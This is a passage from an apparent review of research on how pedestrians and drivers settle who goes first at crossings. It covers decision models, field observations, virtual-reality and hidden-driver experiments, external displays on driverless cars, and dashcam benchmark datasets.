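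Other models let a decision build up over time. In a dual-accumulator model, a person's preference for each of her options and her expectation of what the other side will do build up together, each influencing the other until the process settles. Amir Hossein Kalantari tested this kind of model at the University of Leeds by connecting a driving simulator to a virtual-reality laboratory for pedestrians, so that a driver and a pedestrian could see and react to each other. Each of 32 pairs had 40 encounters, at zebra crossings and unmarked ones, with the car between 3 and 7 s away at the start. *Behavioural models explaining and predicting transparent negotiations* (Markkula, He and colleagues, 2023) summarises the work.

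Kalantari compared five models of who went first. Two of them used the same penalties, for lost time and for the feeling of being on a collision course, and differed only in how they assumed people reason about them. At zebra crossings, the Nash version's predicted probability that the pedestrian would cross first was off by 21 percentage points on average, and the dual-accumulator version's by 6. At unmarked crossings, the errors were 50 and 9 points. So people in this experiment did not play the Nash equilibrium, at least with these penalties.

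A much simpler model also did better than the Nash version. It was a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, using only the car's time to arrival, the pedestrian's waiting time and the type of crossing. Its predictions were off by 12 points at zebra crossings and 16 at unmarked ones. The dual-accumulator model was more accurate, but it had 162 fitted parameters against 128, and the two were practically tied on a common measure that heavily penalises extra parameters. In recordings from two real crossings in Leeds, four of the five models performed about equally well. Markkula, He and colleagues suggest that this is because they could fit the simulator data separately for each pair of people, but could only fit the street data as an average over everybody. Differences between individuals may matter more than the choice of theory.

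Unlike the regression, the dual-accumulator model also models how long a decision takes. Its decision times correlated only weakly with the moment the pedestrian started to walk (r = 0.21, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation).

Schwarting attributes the failure of the selfish Nash model to kindness, and Kalantari attributes the same failure to limited reasoning. The two models should predict different behaviour in some situations. A kind driver yields more readily to someone who has been waiting a long time, while a driver with limited reasoning makes more mistakes when there is little time to decide. Neither study tested one explanation against the other.

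Perceptual models start from what people can see. Crosato and colleagues describe crossing as a sequence in which a pedestrian perceives the car, decides, and then starts to move. The perception stage depends on looming, the growth of the car's image on the pedestrian's retina. For a car of width *w* at distance *d* and speed *v*, the image takes up an angle of about *w*/*d*, which grows at about *wv*/*d*². The pedestrian perceives the car as approaching when this rate passes a threshold.

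This makes a prediction that no game with perfect information would make. If a car 1.8 m wide will arrive in 4 s, its image grows at 0.0135 radians per second at 30 km/h, but at only 0.0081 at 50 km/h, because the faster car is further away. The faster car therefore looks less threatening, although it leaves the pedestrian the same time to cross. Studies that Crosato and colleagues review find that, for the same time to arrival, more pedestrians cross in front of faster cars. A forecaster that assumed rational pedestrians would predict the opposite, since the faster car does more harm if the pedestrian misjudges.

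All these models handle one or two people at a simple crossing. In real negotiations, each side also adjusts several times, and *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* argues that researchers still lack basic knowledge of how this happens. The learned forecasters described earlier scale far better. A token model that samples everyone's next half second of movement based on the scene so far can learn the effects of kindness, looming and misjudgement from recordings, without any theory of rationality.

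Recordings show which movements occur together, but a planner has to predict the effects of its own car's movements. In recorded traffic, pedestrians often step out in front of cars that slow down near a crossing. Sometimes the pedestrian stepped out because the car slowed, and sometimes the driver slowed because he could see that she was about to step out. A network trained on such data can forecast both cases well and still be wrong about what a pedestrian will do if the driverless car slows down now. Experiments such as Kalantari's, in which the researchers control what happens, can separate the two cases.

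## Field observation: how people settle who goes first

The game of chicken doesn't determine whether the car or the pedestrian goes first. To find out how people decide, researchers have stood near crossings or watched hours of film, noting who looked, who slowed down, who waved and who went first. They see ordinary behaviour because they don't intervene, but, much like a driverless car, they can't see what people are thinking.

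### Looking and slowing at crossings

In late 2017, a European research team watched pedestrians and drivers at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens where people cross roads with a speed limit of about 50 km/h (Lee, Madigan and Giles, 2021, *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*). One observer watched the pedestrian and another the driver. Both described what they saw into a voice recorder, then logged it in an app that listed 99 possible events. Out of 989 observations, the team kept 701 in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same stretch of road at about the same time.

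Explicit signals were rare in all three cities. Under 1% of vehicles honked or flashed their lights, and about 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. Movement varied much more, mostly depending on who had priority. At a Munich zebra crossing, 74% of drivers slowed down and 56% stopped. At the sites where drivers had priority, on average 25% slowed and 17% stopped, and at a spot in Munich with no crossing, no driver slowed or stopped.

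Eighty-nine per cent of the pedestrians looked towards the traffic, and about 80% slowed down or stopped before crossing. Slowing at the kerb looks like giving way, but most people who go on to cross do it too, so a forecaster can't easily use it to tell who will cross.

For *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos recorded about 240 hours of driving with windscreen cameras and picked out 346 short clips containing 654 samples of pedestrian behaviour. Four-fifths of the clips come from one Ukrainian city, Kremenchuk. Where there was no signal, more than 90% of pedestrians looked at the approaching car before crossing. Counting only the 261 people filmed from before they stepped out until they crossed, 224 (86%) looked first. People skipped the look when the risk was low. Nobody did so with a car less than 2 s away, and more than half of those who did had over 10 s before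 the car would reach them or faced a car that was already stopping.

Looking is still a poor predictor of crossing, because another 92 people looked and did not cross. What the car did made a bigger difference. At places with no traffic light or stop sign, most people who crossed did so after the driver slowed or stopped. The few who crossed in front of a car that kept its speed or accelerated had an average of 25.7 s to spare, or could see that the car was heading into a traffic jam. Some pedestrians did not cross even though the driver had slowed, and either hesitated or waved the driver on.

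Very short and very long gaps in traffic mostly settle whether a pedestrian crosses. According to *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), a review of older crossing studies, pedestrians usually don't cross when the car is less than 3 s away and very likely do when it is more than 7 s away, though they accept smaller gaps on narrower streets. At 50 km/h, either outcome is plausible when the car is between 42 m and 97 m away. Within that range, the outcome seems to depend on how the encounter unfolds. According to *Interdependence in Vehicle-Pedestrian Encounters and its Implications for Vehicle Automation*, an encounter's starting conditions predict its outcome poorly.

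### A car park with no rules of priority

A zebra crossing mostly settles who goes first. In *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied a car park beside Leeds railway station, where no formal rule decided priority and cars generally stayed below 25 km/h. Over four days, they used the same kind of app to record 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers and 124 between two drivers.

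Pedestrians went first in 65% of their encounters with drivers, and drivers went first in 20%. In the other 15%, nobody had to adjust. Drivers went ahead of a lone pedestrian in 13 of 48 encounters, but did not go ahead of a group in any of 18.

Whether the pedestrian looked towards the driver changed how the driver behaved:

| | Driver kept speed | Driver slowed but didn't stop | Driver stopped |
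|---|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian looked (43)** | 15 | 12 | 16 |
| **Pedestrian didn't look (23)** | 4 | 15 | 4 |

Uttley and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian's look prompts the driver to make a clear decision, while a driver who gets no look is unsure whether the pedestrian has seen the car. Slowing without stopping lets the driver still either go first or give way, and it is roughly what a cautious planner would do with a 50–50 forecast. But pedestrians who looked went first about as often (67% of the time) as those who didn't (61%), a difference well within chance.

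### Drivers negotiating with drivers

Drivers have to settle among themselves who goes first at places such as four-way stops, unprotected left turns (turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow) and lane merges. Researchers have observed these encounters much less than pedestrian crossings. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* introduces 15 recent articles, only two of which report observations of drivers dealing with other drivers in real traffic.

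At a four-way stop, the usual rule is that whoever arrives first goes first. When two cars arrive within half a second of each other, both drivers may think they were first, or both may think they were second. One of them then creeps forward, and if the other stays still, the creeping driver goes first. According to Lee and colleagues' review, earlier researchers found cues such as inching forward at junctions more important than gestures. But a creep of one metre is ambiguous, since a driver may also edge forward to see round a parked van. A forecaster has to watch whether the car keeps coming, which takes time.

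At an unprotected left turn, two road users have a green light at once and one must yield. Counts of left turns are hard to find, but Zhang, Dotzauer and Schießl (2022), in *Analysis of Implicit Communication of Motorists and Cyclists in Intersection*, studied a similar right turn. At a junction in Braunschweig, Germany, motorists turning right and cyclists going straight on have green together, and the cyclists have priority. The team recorded the junction on camera for four weeks and looked for close encounters, in which the two road users passed the point where their paths cross less than 2.5 s apart. They kept the 206 encounters with the cleanest recorded tracks.

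Motorists pushed through first in 29 cases (14%). In 103 cases (50%), the motorist was ahead of the cyclist but let the cyclist through, and in 74 (36%), the motorist was level with or behind the cyclist and had to wait. Motorists who were ahead and gave way took a median of 13.5 s to clear the area, compared with 10.6 s for those who pushed through.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated, at each point of the approach, who would arrive first if both kept their speed and path. Before the stop line, the average car in all three groups was on course to arrive first. Motorists who eventually yielded began to lose that lead only at the stop line or about 20 m before the crossing point. A car at 20 km/h covers 20 m in 3.6 s, so a forecast 8 s ahead would have to be made before the driver's movement showed much about whether they would yield. Until then the priority rule is the best guide, and at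 this junction it was right 86% of the time. That figure applies only to close encounters, because the sample excluded cyclists whom a motorist had let through with plenty of room.

Road users don't always follow priority rules. Zhang and Theisen, in an article summarised by Lee and Domeyer, studied German junctions where the road user coming from the right has priority. Cyclists were more likely than drivers to disregard the rule. Both groups were more likely to give up their priority when they were turning right, when they arrived later, or when the other road user was already close to the centre of the road. Drivers may therefore improve their chances of going first by creeping into the junction early, whatever the rule says, but drivers who were going to go first anyway may also be the ones who get there early.

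The evidence on lane changes and merges comes mostly from what drivers say. In a study also summarised in the editorial, Felbel and colleagues had drivers on German motorways describe lane changes aloud. Of the cues they mentioned, 42% were movements such as drifting towards the lane line, 45% were context such as the spacing of vehicles, and 13% were explicit signals such as indicators. People can't report cues they use without noticing, so the true shares may differ. Still, the pattern fits the Los Angeles merge that Schwarting's team analysed, where a driver let another car in by dropping back.

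In the Leeds car park, drivers signalled to each other in 33% of encounters, mostly with indicators. They flashed their headlights three times in 124 encounters and used the horn once. When one driver signalled, the other kept going at the same speed in 36% of cases, compared with 55% when there was no signal. Uttley and colleagues take this as support for giving driverless cars external signals. But an indicator in a car park usually means that a car is about to turn into a space, and other drivers would have to slow for that with or without the light.

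### Do gestures and looks matter?

Studies disagree about whether people settle who goes first mainly by movement or also by signals and looking. Lee and colleagues conclude that road users in the settings they studied rely on each other's movements. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) cites a study in which nearly 97% of pedestrians made no explicit signal to drivers. However, Rasouli and colleagues report nods or hand gestures in 15% of cases, and Uttley and colleagues link drivers' looking to taking priority. Lee and Domeyer cite American data, analysed by Pipkorn and colleagues, in which drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60% of encounters.

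Studies differ partly because of how they count. Rasouli and colleagues' table lists 162 responses, most of which are stopping, slowing down or getting out of the way. The 13 hand gestures and 11 nods make up 15% of those responses, but less than 4% of the 654 samples. As a share of samples, the Ukrainian and Canadian pedestrians gestured about as rarely as those in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Pipkorn's 60% comes from an analysis that covers gaze and movement as well as waving, so it can't be compared with a count of hand gestures. Looks are the hardest to classify, because a look doesn't move anyone but is still useful to the person looking. A researcher who treats looks as signals will find communication nearly everywhere.

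The link between looking and going first among car park drivers is also weaker than it sounds. When only the second driver looked, that driver went first in 11 of 18 encounters. But when only the first driver looked, the second driver went first in nine encounters and the first driver in six. The clearest pattern is that when neither driver looked, often neither had to give way, probably because there was little to negotiate.

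*Confident but incomplete*, an experiment on deadlocks at T-junctions, suggests that it matters which car a driver looks at. Compared with drivers from the left who stopped, those who went through first without stopping were far less likely to have looked at the car they had to yield to, and more likely to have looked at the car that had to yield to them. A forecaster that records only whether a driver is looking, and not at which car, would miss this difference.

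Speed and layout explain much of the remaining difference. With similar methods, in the same city and the same winter, hand gestures were more common in the slow car park (17% of pedestrians and 12% of drivers) than in the 50 km/h study. The car park sample is small, and six gesturing drivers out of 52 is consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 23%. But more gesturing at low speed is plausible, because a car 3 s away is 42 m off at 50 km/h and only 17 m off at 20 km/h, where a hand behind a windscreen is much easier to see.

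Evidence from the United States points to layout as well:

- In Boston, gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones, as Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, found from film of drivers yielding to pedestrians.
- Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2022) found no significant influence of drivers and pedestrians on each other at traffic lights and stop signs.
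- At marked crossings, time gaps and changes in acceleration mattered most, whereas away from them distance and mutual gaze did, according to Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*.

People seem to fall back on looks and gestures when the road doesn't tell them who goes first.

Whether observers record behaviour on the spot or from film matters less for gestures than for other behaviour. *Validating a methodology for understanding pedestrian–vehicle interactions* (Madigan, Lee and Merat, 2021) compared notes made by observers at a Leeds junction with those made by two other people from rooftop film of the same 50 encounters. The observers on the spot recorded more looks, but both groups found very few explicit signals. The people at the kerb also tended to record that a pedestrian "slowed down"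 where those watching the film recorded "kept pace", which is a serious difference if slowing is supposed to be the main signal. The two sets of notes agreed on 82% of the possible entries, but two people ticking boxes at random at the same rates would agree on about 71%, because most boxes on the form stay empty.

Gestures were rare everywhere Lee and colleagues looked, so country explains little of the difference in their use. They can still work, though. At American crosswalks cited by Uttley and colleagues, drivers gave way about 12% of the time, and up to 45% of the time when the pedestrian held out an arm or raised a hand. The gestures pedestrians make of their own accord are less useful to a forecaster. In Boston they were mostly thanks, and in Rasouli and colleagues' clips they were usually a reply to something the driver had done, by which time the order was often clear. Drivers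 in Boston did use gestures to settle who should go, which a car with nobody at the wheel can't do.

### Customs from place to place

Yielding varies widely. The figures below come from studies that Uttley and colleagues compare with their own, and from Lee and colleagues' two Munich sites.

| Place | Kind of site | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden (1998) | Zebra crossing on a 50 km/h road, away from junctions | Pedestrian had priority in 5% of encounters |
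| United States | 10 crosswalks without signals | Pedestrian had priority in 12% |
| India | 37 intersections | Pedestrian had priority in 54% |
| Munich | Zebra crossing | 56% of drivers stopped, 74% slowed |
| Munich | No crossing | No driver stopped or slowed |
| Leeds | Car park | Pedestrian went first in 78% of encounters where either side gave way |

The two Munich sites differ as much as almost any two countries in the table, so the table is not a ranking of national politeness. The closest match between countries is between the zebra crossings in Sweden and Munich, but those studies are about twenty years apart and measured different things. The site also matters within one American state. Minnesota's transport department watched crossings at 18 intersections with different speed limits, lane counts and signs, and concluded that a combination of measures is likely to work best at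 getting drivers to yield (MnDOT, *Understanding factors that influence driver yielding to pedestrians*, 2024).

Redesigning a street can change how people behave on it, even within the same country. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* (Brill, Payre and colleagues, 2023) reviews a before-and-after video analysis of London's Exhibition Road, which was rebuilt as a shared space. After the change, pedestrians there accepted shorter gaps in traffic and seemed more at ease. Behaviour also depends on who is driving. In a Swedish study that Lee and Domeyer summarise, professional drivers were less likely than others to yield to cyclists.

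The clearest national differences may be in what signals mean. A honk can express anger in one country, while in China it is often a friendly greeting, and in southern Europe a driver may honk while accelerating into a gap. A forecasting model trained in one country could therefore detect a honk correctly in another and still predict the wrong behaviour.

### What an observer cannot see

Observers have to guess at intentions. On the form used in Leeds, they record whether a car slowed "for observed pedestrian" or "due to traffic", which nobody at the kerb can know for certain. Lee and colleagues dropped the category "clearly made eye contact" after a pilot because it was too hard to judge. Asking people afterwards doesn't settle the matter. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 27% of pedestrians said they had used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross. *A qualitative focus groups study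 to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles* cites a survey at a zebra crossing in which 84% said they had tried to make eye contact.

The samples probably also leave out the pedestrians whose intentions are hardest to forecast. Lee and colleagues' observers chose pedestrians whose path suggested that they were about to cross, so they would probably have missed anyone who wanted to cross but hung back from the kerb.

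Causes are even harder to establish from field observation. Drivers in the Leeds car park stopped more often for pedestrians who looked at them, but the observers didn't record exactly where each pedestrian was standing, and a driver will stop for someone directly in front of the car whether or not that person looks at them. Speed, traffic density and road conditions all change together on real streets, so *Operationalizing Dyadic Urban Traffic Interaction Studies* (2025) recommends controlled studies in simulators for questions like these. To learn whether slow traffic or the lack of rules leads people to gesture in the car park, researchers would have to raise the traffic speed there to 50 km/h and change nothing else, which isn't possible.

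## Controlled experiments: which cues pedestrians and drivers use

An experimenter can change one thing about a crossing, such as how early the car brakes or whether anyone seems to be at the wheel, and keep the rest the same. Many of these experiments test what pedestrians will miss when cars have no driver. Eye contact is the obvious candidate because most pedestrians say they look for it.

### Can pedestrians see a driver's eyes?

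In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether eye contact is physically possible. They photographed a car from a pedestrian's eye height at six distances from 5 to 30 m, in nine lighting conditions including sunshine, glare, tree shadow and night. The driver looked straight ahead in some photographs and at the camera in others, and in some the driver's seat was empty.

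They then ran two online experiments with 180 people each. In one, people had to say whether the car had a driver, and in the other, where the driver was looking. Each person judged 12 photographs, all in the same light, and could always answer that they couldn't see.

At 15 m, 91% of answers about where the driver was looking were "I can't see", and 60% were even at 5 m. The driver's presence was easier to make out, but at 25 m about 90% of answers were still "I can't see". When people did judge the driver's gaze, they were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

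Before seeing the photographs, 79% of participants believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen and make eye contact with the driver. Afterwards, 53% did. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that people come up with eye contact as an explanation after the event. For example, a pedestrian might look towards the windscreen, see the car slow, and conclude that the driver met her eye.

They also conclude that in most encounters pedestrians decide "solely based on the kinematics of the vehicle", meaning how it moves. They reason that a car doing 20 mph (32 km/h) covers 30 m in 3.3 s, and few pedestrians will cross in so short a gap. Those who do cross must therefore usually have decided while the car was more than 30 m away, when the driver was practically invisible.

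The photographs are good evidence that pedestrians usually can't read a driver's eyes, though the percentages may understate how often they can. Participants saw still pictures on their own screens, and a turning head is easier to notice than a still one. The evidence for "solely" is much weaker. Nobody in the study crossed a road, and the timing argument assumes that the car keeps its speed. A car that is giving way can be 10 m off and still several seconds from arriving, and many pedestrians wait for a car to slow like this before they cross. In a virtual-reality experiment by Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, 35% of pedestrians facing a yielding car with no special signal set off only when it was 3 to 6 m away, close enough that some of them could have seen the driver.

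A driver's gaze seems to affect pedestrians who can see it. Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, showed 1,835 people videos of an approaching car and asked them to hold down a key while they felt safe to cross. The share holding the key rose from 31% without eye contact to 50% with it, although the car's motion mattered more. The videos were computer-generated and zoomed in, and the car never went faster than about 13 km/h, so the driver's face was far easier to see than it usually is on a street.

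The two studies are consistent if pedestrians use the driver's face when they can see it, which is mostly when the car is close and slow, and otherwise rely on the car's movement.

### What a stare does to a driver

A pedestrian may influence a driver by looking at him, even if she can't see his eyes. In an experiment by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015), described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*, four helpers waited at pedestrian crossings on city streets. They either stared at the approaching driver's face until the car stopped or passed, or looked just above the driver's head. The team recorded 2,560 drivers. According to a journal article on conditions that influence drivers, 67.7% stopped when the pedestrian stared at them and 55.1% when the pedestrian looked above their heads.

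(The Association's summary gives 55% as the share who did *not* stop without a stare, and at least one later paper repeats this. It must be a slip. The same summary has drivers stopping for 65% of the women and 58% of the men, and both figures can't be above the overall average.)

This is consistent with the MIT result because a windscreen is harder to see into than out of in daylight. The pedestrian looks through reflective glass into a dark interior, while the driver looks out at a daylit face. Her stare works if he can see which way she is facing, even if she can't see him. A pedestrian might therefore seek eye contact, see only reflections, and still believe she had made it after the driver stopped.

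It is less clear why a stare works. Guéguen and colleagues suggest that drivers may take it as an unspoken order to stop, or that brief eye contact may make them friendlier. A stare may also simply make the pedestrian look more ready to cross. A second experiment, *Analysis of the Influence of Pedestrians' eye Contact on Drivers' Comfort Boundary*, also found that staged stares changed drivers' speed.

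Drivers can also respond when a pedestrian doesn't look at them. The article that reports Guéguen's percentages describes another study, in which cars passed more slowly when the pedestrian walked without looking at them, though the difference was statistically significant at only one of the two sites. Similarly, drivers in the Leeds car park tended to slow without stopping for pedestrians who hadn't looked at them.

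A driverless car doesn't feel social pressure when someone stares at it, so it can respond only if its sensors detect which way the person is facing and its software has learned what that means. Tests on recorded video are the way to measure how much that cue improves predictions.

### Cars that seem to have nobody at the wheel

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) tested a car with no visible driver among pedestrians before driverless cars were legal on Californian roads. The driver, at Stanford University, wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat and steered by the bottom of the wheel. The car had fake sensors on the roof and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". A colleague with a radio timed each approach so that the car reached a campus crossing just as somebody was about to step out.

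The cameras recorded 67 encounters, 49 at the crossing and 18 at a roundabout busy with cyclists. Of the 30 people the team interviewed, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver. Most people still crossed normally. In the 67 encounters, only two people clearly avoided the car by walking round it, both on the second day, when the hidden driver had been told to drive more aggressively. That day the car approached faster, stopped later, and sometimes started moving again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. People hesitated, slowed down and looked for a driver.

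So pedestrians coped when the car had no driver, until its movement stopped making sense. Dey and Terken, whom AlAdawy and colleagues cite, had similarly argued that in ordinary traffic pedestrians look for eye contact mainly when a car does something they didn't expect.

The study has three limitations. Cars leaving that car park had to stop for pedestrians, so pedestrians and drivers had little to negotiate. The campus is in Silicon Valley, where people may be unusually relaxed about odd cars. The team also never ran the same car with a visible driver, so nobody knows how many people would have hesitated with a driver in view.

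People's feelings seem to change more than their behaviour. In *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (2018), Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues had 24 pedestrians encounter a similar fake driverless car in a car park. The pedestrians felt significantly less safe than with an ordinary car. But in two other hidden-driver experiments that Onkhar and colleagues review, pedestrians decided to cross at about the same moment whether the person in the driving seat was attentive or reading a newspaper. In one of them, the 65 participants said they felt safer when the driver made eye contact, but they started to cross no sooner. These samples are too small to rule out a modest effect on timing, which matters more to a forecaster than how pedestrians feel.

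### Braking, speed and distance

If pedestrians rely mainly on a car's movement, the way it brakes should affect when they cross. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, used two braking patterns at a crossing in Spain. In both, the car approaches at 30 km/h and stops at the crossing. One car brakes at 0.9 m/s², starting 39 m away, and the other at 1.8 m/s², starting 19 m away. By the point where the second car starts braking, the first has already slowed to 21 km/h, and a pedestrian has had about two and a half seconds to notice.

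*A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that pedestrians generally started crossing sooner when the vehicle braked early. Early braking also showed them that the vehicle intended to give way and made them comfortable. They saw late, abrupt braking as aggressive, and it lowered their trust in the technology.

Pedestrians may not cross in front of a car that would stop for them if it doesn't show this beforehand. *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) recorded 328 crossing attempts against cars that followed different patterns of approach. Few people managed to cross when the pattern was meant to deter them, and few managed it when the car braked only after they had entered the road. From the kerb, a car that will stop if someone steps out looks the same as one that won't. This weakens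 Millard-Ball's argument that pedestrians will exploit cars that always yield, at least until people have learned to recognise these cars and trust them.

A car's low speed can make pedestrians either more or less willing to cross, so a forecaster can't assume its effect is always the same. When a car keeps going, pedestrians are more willing to cross in front of it if it is moving faster, which looming helps explain. When the car is yielding, according to *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024), the pattern tends to reverse, and people read a low speed at close range as a sign that the car is giving way. Drivers can exaggerate this signal by braking harder than they need to and stopping well short of the crossing.

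Slowing down is also ambiguous, because a car may be slowing for something other than the pedestrian. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues studied this problem with thirty people in Leeds, who wore virtual-reality headsets and stood beside a single-lane road, with a queue at a red light 34 m to their left. Two cars came from the right at 30 mph (48 km/h), 3 s apart. The first always drove past to join the queue. The second either braked at 2.43 m/s² to stop for the pedestrian or braked at 1.52 m/s² to join the queue.

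A car braking to yield is hard to tell from one slowing for the lights. Two seconds into braking, the yielding car is 18 m away and doing 31 km/h, while the other is 16 m away and doing 37 km/h. People could still partly tell them apart. With no signal from the car, 21% set off while a yielding car was between 6 and 39 m away, compared with 11% when the car was slowing for the lights.

Few people started in that middle stretch in either case. When the car was yielding, most either started crossing at once, with the car about 40 m away, or waited until it had nearly stopped. Once a car has begun to slow, a good multi-future forecast therefore needs to include both an early crossing and a late one. If the car brakes early and clearly, some of the people who would have waited will probably cross sooner.

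### External displays

Since a driverless car can't wave anyone across, researchers and carmakers have proposed dozens of exterior displays, called external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs). They include strips of light that pulse when the car is giving way, written messages, pedestrian symbols, and faces or eyes. Most designers now prefer displays that show what the car is going to do over instructions to cross, because the car may not detect other dangers to pedestrians.

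In laboratory studies, a clear display usually influences people's responses in addition to the car's movement. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, tracked the eyes of 61 people as they watched videos of a car that either stopped or drove past. The car had a human driver, or no driver, or no driver plus, in successive versions, a written label, a roof sensor and a display with a flashing symbol. Whether the car braked had by far the largest effect on people's decisions. The symbol made them decide sooner and spend less time looking. The label and the sensor, which many of the cars now on trial carry, drew more and longer looks but left decisions unchanged.

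*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested the widest range of road users so far, putting 40 people in virtual reality as a pedestrian, a cyclist on a stationary bike and a driver with a steering wheel. The driverless car had a band of light on all four sides that pulsed when the car was going to yield. The driver faced a deadlock at a German junction with no signs. The participant wanted to turn left and had to wait for a car from the right, which had to wait for the oncoming driverless car, which had to wait for the participant. The cyclist was riding straight on past a driverless car that was due to turn right.

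In all three roles, people felt safer with the light, trusted the car more, found the light useful and had to think less. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design could serve everybody, which may be right, but 40 people are too few to rule out differences between the roles. The scenes also focused on cars that did yield, so they can't show how people respond to a misleading light. In the pedestrian scene, the human-driven cars in the far lane never stopped, and a light on the near car gives a pedestrian no information about them.

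On a real street, many pedestrians don't notice a car's display. Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, drove a car with a hidden driver round the University of Nottingham's campus and filmed 520 pedestrians. The car carried either no display or one of three, including a cartoon face that smiled and announced "I am giving way". Of the 43 people surveyed who had been waiting to cross, 25 hadn't noticed a display before they crossed, and only ten said it had influenced them. Asked for the most important information, 40% named the car's speed, 29% its distance and 16% the display.

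Almost everyone crossed in front of the car whatever it was showing. When it showed a smiling face, people looked at it for 2.9 s on average, compared with 1.9 s when there was no display, and took 8.5 s to cross instead of 7.6 s. Large and colleagues attributed the extra time to curiosity. The car kept to 20 mph and gave way to everybody, so no one needed the display to cross safely.

### Over-trust

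The opposite risk is that people notice and understand a display but believe it when they shouldn't. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested this at the University of Leeds in a room-sized simulator with projections on the walls, where people could walk freely. Participants knew in advance that a pulsing light band meant the car was yielding. They crossed 36 times, and in 18 of those trials the light came on and the car stopped. In the 37th, the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept going at 30 mph.

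Nineteen of the 53 people in the analysis (36%) were on the road when the car went by. In earlier trials in which the car hadn't stopped and had shown no light, the same 53 people had been on the road only four times in 636. When the light failed again after another 12 trials, five were on the road. Most people had learned from the first failure to check that the car was really slowing, but on a real street that failure could have been fatal.

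A car's signal light can mislead a pedestrian even when the car is working properly, because it may come on for another pedestrian or for an obstacle further down the road. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues reproduced this by showing the same signal whether the second car was stopping for the participant or for the red traffic light. They compared no signal, a slow-pulsing band of light, and flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to let people go first. Participants got no explanation of either signal. The table gives the share who set off while the car was between 6 and 39 m away.

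| Signal | Car was yielding to the pedestrian | Car was slowing for the traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% |
| Pulsing light band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

The unfamiliar light band made little difference. Flashing headlights encouraged people to cross whether or not the car was going to stop for them. The experiment produced 14 collisions, all with cars that were slowing for traffic lights, and 11 of them involved flashing headlights. Collisions occurred in about 6% of such trials with flashing headlights and under 1% in the other two conditions. Five participants accounted for all 14 collisions, so the rate for pedestrians in general is very uncertain. As the trials went on, people became more cautious and relied less on the signal.

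A signal therefore seems to affect people only if they know what it means, and it can then override what the car's movement shows. This makes flashed headlights both effective and dangerous. If a driverless car lights up a sign for one pedestrian, its forecasts for everyone else who can see the sign should also change, but a model trained on recordings of cars without displays cannot have learned by how much.

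### What staged encounters leave out

Virtual reality lets researchers study how people react to an approaching car without endangering them, but participants know the car can't hurt them. They can behave either less or more cautiously than they would on a real road. Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded seven of their 60 participants because they kept walking out in front of cars that weren't stopping, and Lee, Sidorov and colleagues excluded one who was hit in 17 of 18 trials. But when Martín Serrano and colleagues had 18 people use a real crossing in Spain and a virtual copy of it, the participants were more cautious in the copy. Absolute numbers from a simulator, such as the 36% above, shouldn't be applied to real streets. Differences between conditions are probably safer to use, since the artificial setting affects both.

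The participants were also all young adults, aged 20 to 36 in Lee, Sidorov and colleagues' study, 18 to 35 in Kaleefathullah's and 18 to 27 in Lyu's. Most of them crossed alone, without children or shopping to manage or a bus to catch. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues asked people to cross between the two cars if they felt comfortable, which removed the need to work out whether someone wants to cross at all. On a real pavement, that is a large part of predicting what a pedestrian will do.

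In many of these experiments, the car also follows a script. In the trials that ended in collisions, it didn't brake for the person in front of it, as a real driverless car would try to. It also didn't creep forward, hesitate or change its plan in response to what the pedestrian did. Only the pedestrian adapts, so the encounter isn't an interaction under Markkula and colleagues' definition. Experiments like Kalantari's, in which both sides can react, come closer, but they remain much rarer than experiments with one person and a scripted car.

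## Benchmark tests: will this pedestrian cross?

Unlike the staged encounters, video filmed from ordinary cars includes people who may not want to cross. Researchers label the video by hand, noting who went on to cross, then test whether a forecaster can predict this from the footage just before. The forecaster outputs the probability that a person will cross, not a predicted path.

### Two sets of dashcam video

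Most of this work uses two public datasets from York University in Toronto. *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) introduced the first, the 346 clips used in *Agreeing to Cross*, most of them filmed in Ukraine. Each clip lasts 5 to 15 s, and labels mark when a pedestrian walks, stands, looks or crosses. JAAD records the speed of the filming car only in categories such as "moving slow".

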